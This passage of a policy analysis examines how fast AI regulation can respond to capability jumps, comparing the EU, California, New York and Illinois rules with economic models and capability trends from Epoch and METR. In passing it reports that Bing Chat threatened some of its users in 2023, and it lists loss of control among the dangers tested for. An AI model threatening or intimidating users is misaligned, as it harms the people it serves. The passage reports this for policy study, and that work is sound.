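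### Applying the warning-time condition

The table sets out the clocks together. Where a duty hasn't started yet, it gives the year in which it does.

| Instrument | Scheduled review | Deadline for reporting incidents | Regular reports on internal use | What can change without new legislation | Time from introduction to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yearly for high-risk uses and bans; wider evaluation by August 2028, then every four years | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the code | None | High-risk list, compute threshold, code of practice | 51 months for general-purpose models |
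| California SB 53 | Yearly recommendations on three definitions, from 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Every 3 months, or another schedule that the developer specifies | Which federal reporting rules count as a substitute | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Yearly report with recommended updates, from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger (2027) | Every 3 months, or another agreed schedule (2027) | Implementing rules, possibly with extra reporting | 22 months |
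| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly report with recommended updates, from 2029 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger (2027) | Every 3 months, or another agreed schedule (2027) | Which federal rules count as a substitute | 11 months from the February 2026 bill; 23 for frameworks and audits |
| UK approach | None in a frontier AI statute | None specific to frontier models | None | Regulators' guidance, within existing powers | No statute |
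| Company frameworks | Set by the company; at least yearly under California law | Set by the company, beyond its legal duties | Set by the company, beyond its legal duties | Everything, with publication within 30 days in California | No legislation needed |

Take California first. Suppose, as before, that a signpost sits three doublings below the dangerous level and capability doubles every four months, which gives 12 months of warning. A company's internal model crosses the signpost the day after the company has sent its quarterly summary, so the Office of Emergency Services hears about it three months later. SB 53 gives the office no power to restrict the model, and a stronger response needs a new law. If that law moves as fast as SB 53 did, it takes nine months to pass and three more to come into force:

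**3 months to detect + 9 to decide + 3 to implement = 15 months**

The response takes effect three months after the danger arrives. If capability doubled every seven months instead, there would be 21 months of warning, and the same response would be in place six months early. At the original doubling rate, legislators could save the last three months by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The response would then take 12 months, leaving no margin.

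All of this is optimistic about how quickly the state could act, because it assumes that the company tested for the right capability, that the summary made the result clear, and that someone introduced a bill the same day. The yearly recommendations are even slower. A development just after one report might not be covered until the next, up to 12 months later, and passing a new law would bring the total to about 24 months, which is too late even at the seven-month doubling time.

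The EU's compute threshold is a closer case. Suppose developers find a way to train dangerous models with less than 10^25 operations, and the Commission wants to lower the threshold to bring those models under the Act. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the existing threshold, but these models don't meet it, so detection might take two months. The Commission might need another six months to consult and draft a delegated act (this is a guess, since the Act sets no period), and scrutiny by Parliament and the Council might take three to six more. The rule would then change after 11 to 14 months, against 12 months of warning, and the newly covered companies would still have to comply. The Commission can act faster on a single model by designating it as posing systemic risk, which doesn't require changing the threshold. If several companies used the new method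 at once, the Commission could in principle designate each of their models, provided it knew about them.

### What regulators miss inside companies

Companies have the least obligation to tell regulators about models they use only internally. Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law, and found that each has gaps that can let internal use escape oversight.

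First, it is unclear what the law covers. California and New York both require a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defined "extensively", so a company can't tell from the statute whether the word refers to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. Illinois has since copied the wording without adding a definition.

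The EU rules cover internal use indirectly. The Act refers to general-purpose models only when a developer places them on the market, but an explanatory recital treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most models doing real work inside a company, and that the exemption for scientific research shouldn't protect a model that speeds up commercial development. They also write that regulators would receive only a general safety framework for these internal models, because the code requires the detailed report only for models on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market under the recital, the detailed report should be due as well. A court or the Commission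 will have to settle the question, and until then a developer can defend the reading that requires less of it.

Internal models also change in ways that reviews tied to a calendar or a release date can miss. Customers want a stable version, but a company can retrain its internal model every night, give it access to more systems and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily through February. By March the model may be considerably more capable, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it would not have had to disclose any of them. The company would eventually send its quarterly summary, but without the underlying test results.

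They also describe a circular problem. A regulator often needs to know that a model exists before it can demand details about it, but an internal model has no customers, reviewers or competitors to reveal it. The clearest example is the proposed federal law, which would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but would ban non-compliant deployment only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part in the programme, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower. New York's register lists the large developers operating in the state, but not their models.

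Quarterly summaries are still a real improvement over no reporting. In the earlier example of eight months' hidden internal use, they would cut the share of warning time lost from two thirds to a quarter, if the company assessed the model and described it honestly. Kwon and Casper complain that officials in California and New York have no independent way to check whether a company has done so.

California's legislators considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement, according to the California Legislature analysis. Illinois, which acted after Kwon and Casper had published, will require annual audits from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the audit covers whether the developer complied with its reporting duties and its own framework, not how dangerous its models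 are, and the state receives only a redacted copy of the result.

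## The case for learning before regulating, and what a jump does to it

California, New York and Illinois mostly ask developers for information and leave stricter rules for later. The argument for that order has four premises.

Early rules are often wrong because officials have to guess which dangers will matter. In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour. They neglected the pressure vessels, which were far more dangerous because they could explode.

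With each year of use, regulators who wait learn more about what goes wrong, how often and for whom, and they can then write rules that target the harms that occurred.

Bad rules are also hard to undo, and they can do damage before anyone enforces them. Gans (2024) cites a study that found patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability law became possible.

Finally, the harm done in the meantime has to be tolerable, which is the incremental-progress assumption's claim about early harms.

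The case for waiting depends on officials learning about AI's risks in the meantime, and on any harm during the wait being tolerable. A capability jump threatens both premises, because officials can learn little about a dangerous ability before it exists, and if it arrives between reviews, it may do more harm than expected. Legislators who expect a jump therefore have more reason to act early, but they are also less able to tell which rules would help.

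### Option value

The economics behind this argument dates from 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose a government can build a dam that will earn 60 but flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or 100, and a survey next year will settle which. On average the valley is worth 50, so building now gains 10 and seems worthwhile. If the government waits, it will build only if the survey finds the valley worthless, so it has an even chance of gaining 60 or nothing, an average of 30. The extra 20 is the option value of waiting, and it justifies the delay unless the delay costs more than that. A planner who considers only the valley's average value will overlook the option value and build too often.

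The option has value because flooding is permanent. If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for free, it might as well build at once.

Option value is the benefit of delaying a hard-to-reverse step until more is known. Opponents of early regulation apply the idea to legislation, since a bad law may last for decades. People who fear the technology apply it to the technology's release, which they want to hold back for the same reason. Option value therefore favours neither side until someone establishes which mistake is harder to reverse and how much harm it would do. Laws can be changed, though slowly; the EU needed about eight months to postpone some of its AI duties. A licensing scheme may acquire defenders, but a legislature that regrets it keeps the power to repeal it, whereas nobody can recall stolen model weights or an engineered virus.

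### Three arguments for learning as you go

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser advise against waiting to regulate, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They consider the choice between bad rules and no rules a false one because it assumes that governments get only one attempt. But they admit that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability to revision, so rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed. This is a large concession, because their proposal depends on institutions being good at revising rules.

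Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests learning faster by developing AI safety rules like software products, with a rough early version that its makers keep correcting. His concern is that mature practices could take decades. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, but nobody can yet say which steps of making a weapon an AI model would help with, for whom, or by how much. Firm answers may come only after the dangerous models exist. Karnofsky sees "if a model can do X, we will do Y" commitments as first attempts at such rules. He suggests that critics should worry less about how rigorous these commitments are than about how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the questions they left open.

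However, frequent revision is a poor test by itself, because companies may revise their rules in response to what they learn about their competitors as well as their models. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.0 when the company dropped its promise to pause.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the most developed case for expecting enough time to learn. In 2025 they described AI as a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. It may transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is justified in such fields. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate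 in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Even chatbots were used less than the headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Regulators can also learn from failures, as they did when they introduced new circuit breakers after the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

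Slow adoption protects patients from a bad hospital tool, because a hospital has to buy the tool first. It offers much less protection against an accident inside the company that built the tool, or against an attacker, who needs access to only one model and doesn't need anyone's approval. The normal-technology view is therefore a better argument for patience about medical software than about cyberattacks or biological weapons. For catastrophic risks, the view relies on resilience, which has an advantage if progress is sudden, because stronger defences help even when an attack comes without warning.

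### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The law firm Wiggin points out that recommending particular policies was outside the report's scope. The contributors would have found it hard to agree on any, since they include Narayanan and Kapoor as well as Stephen Casper, a critic of their kind of caution about regulation.

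In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. The available evidence isn't a fair sample, partly because developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A clean record can mislead, too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

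Their solution depends on separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection, reports on compute, and a register of frontier models that includes unreleased ones. By their count in February 2025, the EU had met 14 of the 15 at least in part. The UK and the US had each fully met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI. The three state laws have since filled some of the American gaps.

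Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. They complain that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, and add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used similar calls for more research to delay controls. These are good reasons to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The two groups also disagree less than the tone suggests, mainly about licences and bans. A duty to register a model is hardly a highly committal policy, and Bommasani's group also called for a registry, monitoring and incident reporting, though it didn't say what part regulators should play.

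Some object that the 15 measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones. Others fear that paperwork would lead to tougher rules. They seem right to answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to mean. But process rules mainly shorten the time officials need to detect a danger. If capability doubled every month, the institution in the earlier examples would still respond too late, even if companies told it everything immediately.

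### Two economic models

Economists have also asked how cautiously a society should proceed while still learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster happens at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

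As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that there will be one, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, their belief changes at the rate

**dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)**

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Twenty quiet years reduce μ to about 8 percent, and forty reduce it to about 3. A sector should switch when

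**extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lifetime loss if stuck**

The best path is therefore gradual adoption. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt AI first, and the rest follow more quickly once a disaster looks unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology should, after an initial period, spread more slowly if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. In their example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, the first sectors switch to it after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If it improves by 3.8 percent, the first sectors switch after about 9 years, but the last switch only after almost 60.

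This happens because the damage grows with the technology. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year adds up to 1/0.014, or about 71 times its first-year value. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, it adds up to 1/0.002, or 500 times. The result is therefore very sensitive to the growth and discount rates, and it reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with the output.

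The model assumes that capability grows at a constant rate, without jumps, and that a disaster, if one is coming, is as likely to arrive in one year as in the next, however capable the technology has become. That is why years without a disaster are reassuring in the model. If the danger appears only above some level of capability, twenty safe years below that level are little evidence about what happens above it, and a jump could push capability past that level just when society was most confident.

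Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans instead assumes that people learn by using it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers. This is hard to assess before companies deploy AI, so slowing deployment would delay learning about the harm as well as the harm itself. Gans's argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the deployment, because people may then learn of a harm too late to do anything about it.

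*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns privately as it pushes a technology further. The developer wants to go further than the regulator would like, and the regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the developer will discover. The policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee for taking part, with no further tax on development up to a hard limit.

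Below the limit, the regulator does best to leave the developer alone. The developer is keener to continue, so any news bad enough to make it stop would have made the regulator want to stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer will continue as long as it is 60 percent sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would insist on 90 percent. The developer starts at 65 percent, and each step without an accident raises its confidence, to 70, 75 and then 80. It never finds a reason to stop, although the regulator would have stopped at each of those points. For a wide class of policies without a hard limit, this is the worst case, and the regulator's losses can grow without bound.

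When the regulator learns too, the limit should loosen as the regulator becomes more confident and tighten as it becomes more worried, regardless of the developer's own confidence. This is adaptive regulation, but Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer has to stop at the limit until the regulator is satisfied, whereas developers under California's SB 53 can continue until the legislature acts.

A limit like this would also hold during some kinds of jump. If it caps training compute, a developer that reaches the cap in a week instead of two years still has to stop. But it would fail if a new method produced a dangerous model with less compute. The limit is the best policy only for a regulator who judges policies by their worst outcome. Someone who thinks that outcome very unlikely may reasonably object to halting a useful technology because of it.

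### When to wait, hedge or regulate

Neither model allows for rules that are badly aimed or hard to repeal, which are the main worries of people who want to wait. A cruder calculation can include them. Suppose legislators are deciding what to do until the next review. Strict rules now would cause a loss of 10 and prevent all the harm. Waiting causes no loss unless the technology is dangerous (probability 0.1) and a jump comes before the review (probability p), in which case the loss is 1,000. A hedge, such as keeping a team of testers ready and strengthening the defences of likely targets, causes a loss of 2 but reduces the loss of 1,000 to 500.

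The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × p × 1,000, or 100p. With the hedge it is 2 + 50p.

| Chance of a jump before the review (p) | Wait | Wait with the hedge | Strict rules | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Wait |
| 0.10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | Wait with the hedge |
| 0.20 | 20 | 12 | 10 | Strict rules |

Waiting comes out best when p is below 0.04, waiting with the hedge is best between 0.04 and 0.16, and strict rules are best above 0.16. All the figures are invented, so the calculation is mainly useful for seeing what changes the answer.

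If the strict rules are badly aimed and prevent only 80 percent of the loss, they cost 10 + 20p, and the hedge stays cheapest until p reaches about 0.27. If instead the rules are so hard to repeal that they end up costing 50, the hedge stays cheapest until p reaches 0.96. The usual complaints about early regulation therefore substantially weaken the case for strict rules, but they don't strengthen the case for waiting without a hedge, which is still cheapest only when p is below 0.04.

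The value of p also depends on the length of the review cycle. If there is a 5 percent chance of a jump each year, p is 0.05 with a yearly review and about 0.19 with a four-year one. If strict rules and the hedge have mostly one-off costs, the same legislators should hedge under a yearly review and regulate strictly under a four-year one. p should also cover the time between the review and new rules taking effect, which may be long.

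Legislators are unlikely to agree on the chance that the technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite research on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. If the chance of danger is 0.005, waiting without a hedge has the lowest expected loss until p reaches 0.8. If it is 0.5, waiting is best only when p is below 0.008, the hedge is best from there to about 0.03, and strict rules are best above that. People also disagree about p itself, including the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of progress into months or less. The hedge wastes only 2 if nothing happens, but it would still leave a loss of 500 if the worst happened.

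### Anthropic's move from transparency to testing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of learning in stages. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. Anthropic had also learned from its own safety policy how a rigid list of requirements can go wrong. Items that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the effort (presumably a figure of speech), while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Casper and colleagues may therefore underestimate the burden of process rules, although registering a model takes much less work than meeting the requirements Amodei has in mind.

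Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025, including SB 53, hoping the evidence they produced would help legislators write precise rules later. Amodei now thinks it is time for binding rules. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others. He would let the government block or reverse a release, using aviation regulation as a model.

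These proposals are probably better aimed than anything Anthropic could have written in 2023, which is the benefit advocates of waiting promise. But the main evidence Amodei cites is Claude Mythos Preview, a model his own company built, rather than a report filed under a transparency law. He reckons the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology. If a federal testing law took just under a year, as SB 53 did, it would start in mid-2027. With capability doubling every four months, models would by then be about eight times as capable as when he wrote.

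Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It plans to put substantial money behind its proposal, and a large developer can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small rival. Describing its model as of "global and national strategic consequence" may also help sales. But the government could use the same powers to block Anthropic's own releases.

Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and may need even stricter rules. He advises against writing those rules yet, for much the same reason he gave in 2024 for waiting, and suggests preparing to respond faster instead. How well this works will depend on the danger. Like Chan and colleagues, Amodei expects severe biological risks to be much harder to manage than cyberattacks.

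## Whether AI progress has been gradual so far

How long legislators can safely wait depends heavily on p, the chance of a jump before the next review. A common way to estimate the chance of a rare event is to count how often similar events have happened, and researchers have tried this for jumps in technology.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. For each new record, it calculates how many years early the record arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the invention counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

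The researchers counted 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, but many of these came from short or noisy records, where a surprising point is weak evidence of a real jump. Only ten events were clearly at least a century ahead of the earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons were among the largest jumps, with energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. About a third of the trends contained such a break, which is probably an upper limit for technology in general because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

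On average, a trend had 0.001 of these very large jumps a year, which is about a 0.4 percent chance of one over a four-year review cycle. This rate is too narrow a basis for deciding to wait, even though waiting without a hedge was the best option in the invented example whenever p was below 4 percent. It counts only jumps of at least a century's progress, which is far too high a bar for AI policy. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in computer chess or in AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI. A jump of four years, like the one in chess in 2008, could still overwhelm a law that officials review every four years. The average also includes long periods when hardly anyone was trying to beat the record, and a regulator has to worry about many AI skills at once.

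Some of the jumps had gradual causes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop transatlantic flight, which in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Similarly, a ballistic missile must be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, and Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the resulting jump in crossing speed. Nuclear weapons would have been harder to predict, since they depended on newly discovered physics and on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material.

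Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. In fourteen of the fifteen trends with at least one sharp change of rate, a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation. If it holds, a regulator who has just seen a jump should plan for faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

### The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

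People argued about whether AI progress would be sudden long before there were language models to measure. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought a single project could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else.

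Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* made a new case for gradual progress, which he and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He expects companies to have found most of the easy improvements by then because so much money is at stake. Yudkowsky replies that some inventions do very little until they suddenly work, and gives the example of human intelligence, which developed quickly from ape intelligence. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effects out of the economic statistics until very late.

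Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be very fast for a legislature. He defines it as economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent recently. Both men therefore describe futures too fast for a four-year review cycle, and they disagree mainly about whether a few years of obvious warning would come first.

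Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions on which they disagreed. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Both thought it unlikely, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is weak evidence about the larger question.

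### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

In 2022 the argument moved to language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

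Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers scored the tests had created many of these leaps. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p (here not the chance of a jump), independently of the others. If the answer has L symbols, then

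**chance of a fully correct answer = p^L**

For an answer of ten symbols, steady progress on each symbol produces a sudden rise in the score:

| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the leaps in performance mostly became smooth curves. They also used larger sets of questions and found that the small models' accuracy was slightly above zero. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the leaps came from how the models were measured. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because some abilities also appeared abruptly on multiple-choice questions.

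Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that many leaps in AI capability were predictable in principle. But the consequences can still be abrupt, because they often depend on whether a model completes a whole task. An attack that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so a regulator who counts only completed attacks will see almost none until the success rate is already rising fast. Measuring success on individual steps as well could give the regulator earlier warning.

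### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the top score hardly moved for almost a year. Progress then sped up by about 90 percent, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, followed in September. Since then the top score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

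The arrival of reasoning models is the closest the index comes to showing a jump. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model at the time, released six days earlier, scored 135.2. At a growth rate of 6 points a year, o1 was about 15 months ahead. That would be an unwelcome surprise between two yearly reviews, but a capability jump implies a lead of several years. The faster growth that followed has mattered more, which fits Grace's observation about older technologies.

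This change of pace took a long time to measure. Epoch's analysis used data up to late 2025, more than a year and a half after the date it gives for the acceleration. Others probably suspected it sooner, but researchers need several new models to distinguish a steeper trend from one unusually good release. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range that covers more than five months of progress at the current rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty.

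A single trend line for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year but roughly doubled their rate of progress in late 2025. OpenAI had by then been leading for a year, so the frontier didn't speed up a second time. The data for a single company are sparse, but if this is right, a regulator who watched only the top score would not have noticed that a company had doubled its rate of progress until it caught up with the leader.

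In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, but unreleased models may be further along. Globaia summarises a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimated a higher trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

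METR also produces the best-known estimates of time horizons. Its doubling times for the 50 percent horizon vary widely. The figures below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), except for the last two columns, which are calculated from them. As in the earlier examples, the warning time assumes a signpost three doublings below the danger.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Warning time |
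|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, new tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 months |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 16 months |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 13 months |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | just under 9 months |

The choice of tasks matters. When METR introduced the new set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models hadn't changed. The choice of period matters even more. A post called *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on compute.

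By comparison, ordinary mistakes in the analysis have had small effects. In a later post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one error lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, which is less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. But METR also warns that modelling choices affect the results more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure.

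An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has now reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for the model, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do almost everything in a test, its score doesn't show whether it could do work twice as hard or twenty times as hard. In the earlier example, the danger began at tasks of 160 hours and officials put their signpost at 20 hours. That is above METR's 16-hour limit, so they couldn't reliably tell when a model had crossed it. Longer tasks would help, but evaluators have to find out how long skilled people need for each one, and a task that takes a month is expensive to time.

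There is also evidence that these horizons exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. That is a fast rise, but it leaves the agents far short of a 16-hour horizon.

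Officials who worry mainly about jobs may therefore have more time than METR's chart suggests. I am less confident of this for cyberattacks, because attackers, like test designers, can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

### When one skill moves faster than the index

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, the latter according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with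 a different harness that used OpenAI's memory-management features. The comparison over time should leave that result out, but it shows how much of a model's ability can depend on the software around it.

Whether the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent looks like a leap may again depend on the scale. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled each month up to July and then rose nearly fourfold by September, so growth was fast but did not come in a single leap. Three points from different companies can't establish a law, and nobody could have projected the trend in March, when there was only one point. A legislature would have had about six months between models failing the test almost completely and mostly passing it.

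AI cyber capabilities have also exceeded expectations. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both above its earlier trend lines. On the ECI, however, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, about where steady growth of 14 points a year would have put the frontier. Two models are too few to show whether cyber progress has sped up or made a single large jump. But a regulator who relied on the general index would have had no reason to examine cyber capabilities separately.

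This can happen because a broad index dilutes gains in any one skill. In a simple average of 40 tests, a model that gains 60 points on one test raises the average by only 1.5. The ECI uses a more complicated statistical model, but it also compresses many results into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between the mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the current pace.

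Individual releases can be much more uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the coding score rose from 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1 to 69.9 percent for its successor, Fable 5.2. The score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent, with improvement even on tasks Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model for. OpenAI likewise called GPT-6 Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities", but reported a more modest gain in using a computer, from 65.7 to 72.6 percent. Companies have an interest in describing a new product as a leap, so the institute's comparison with earlier trends is better evidence than OpenAI's wording.

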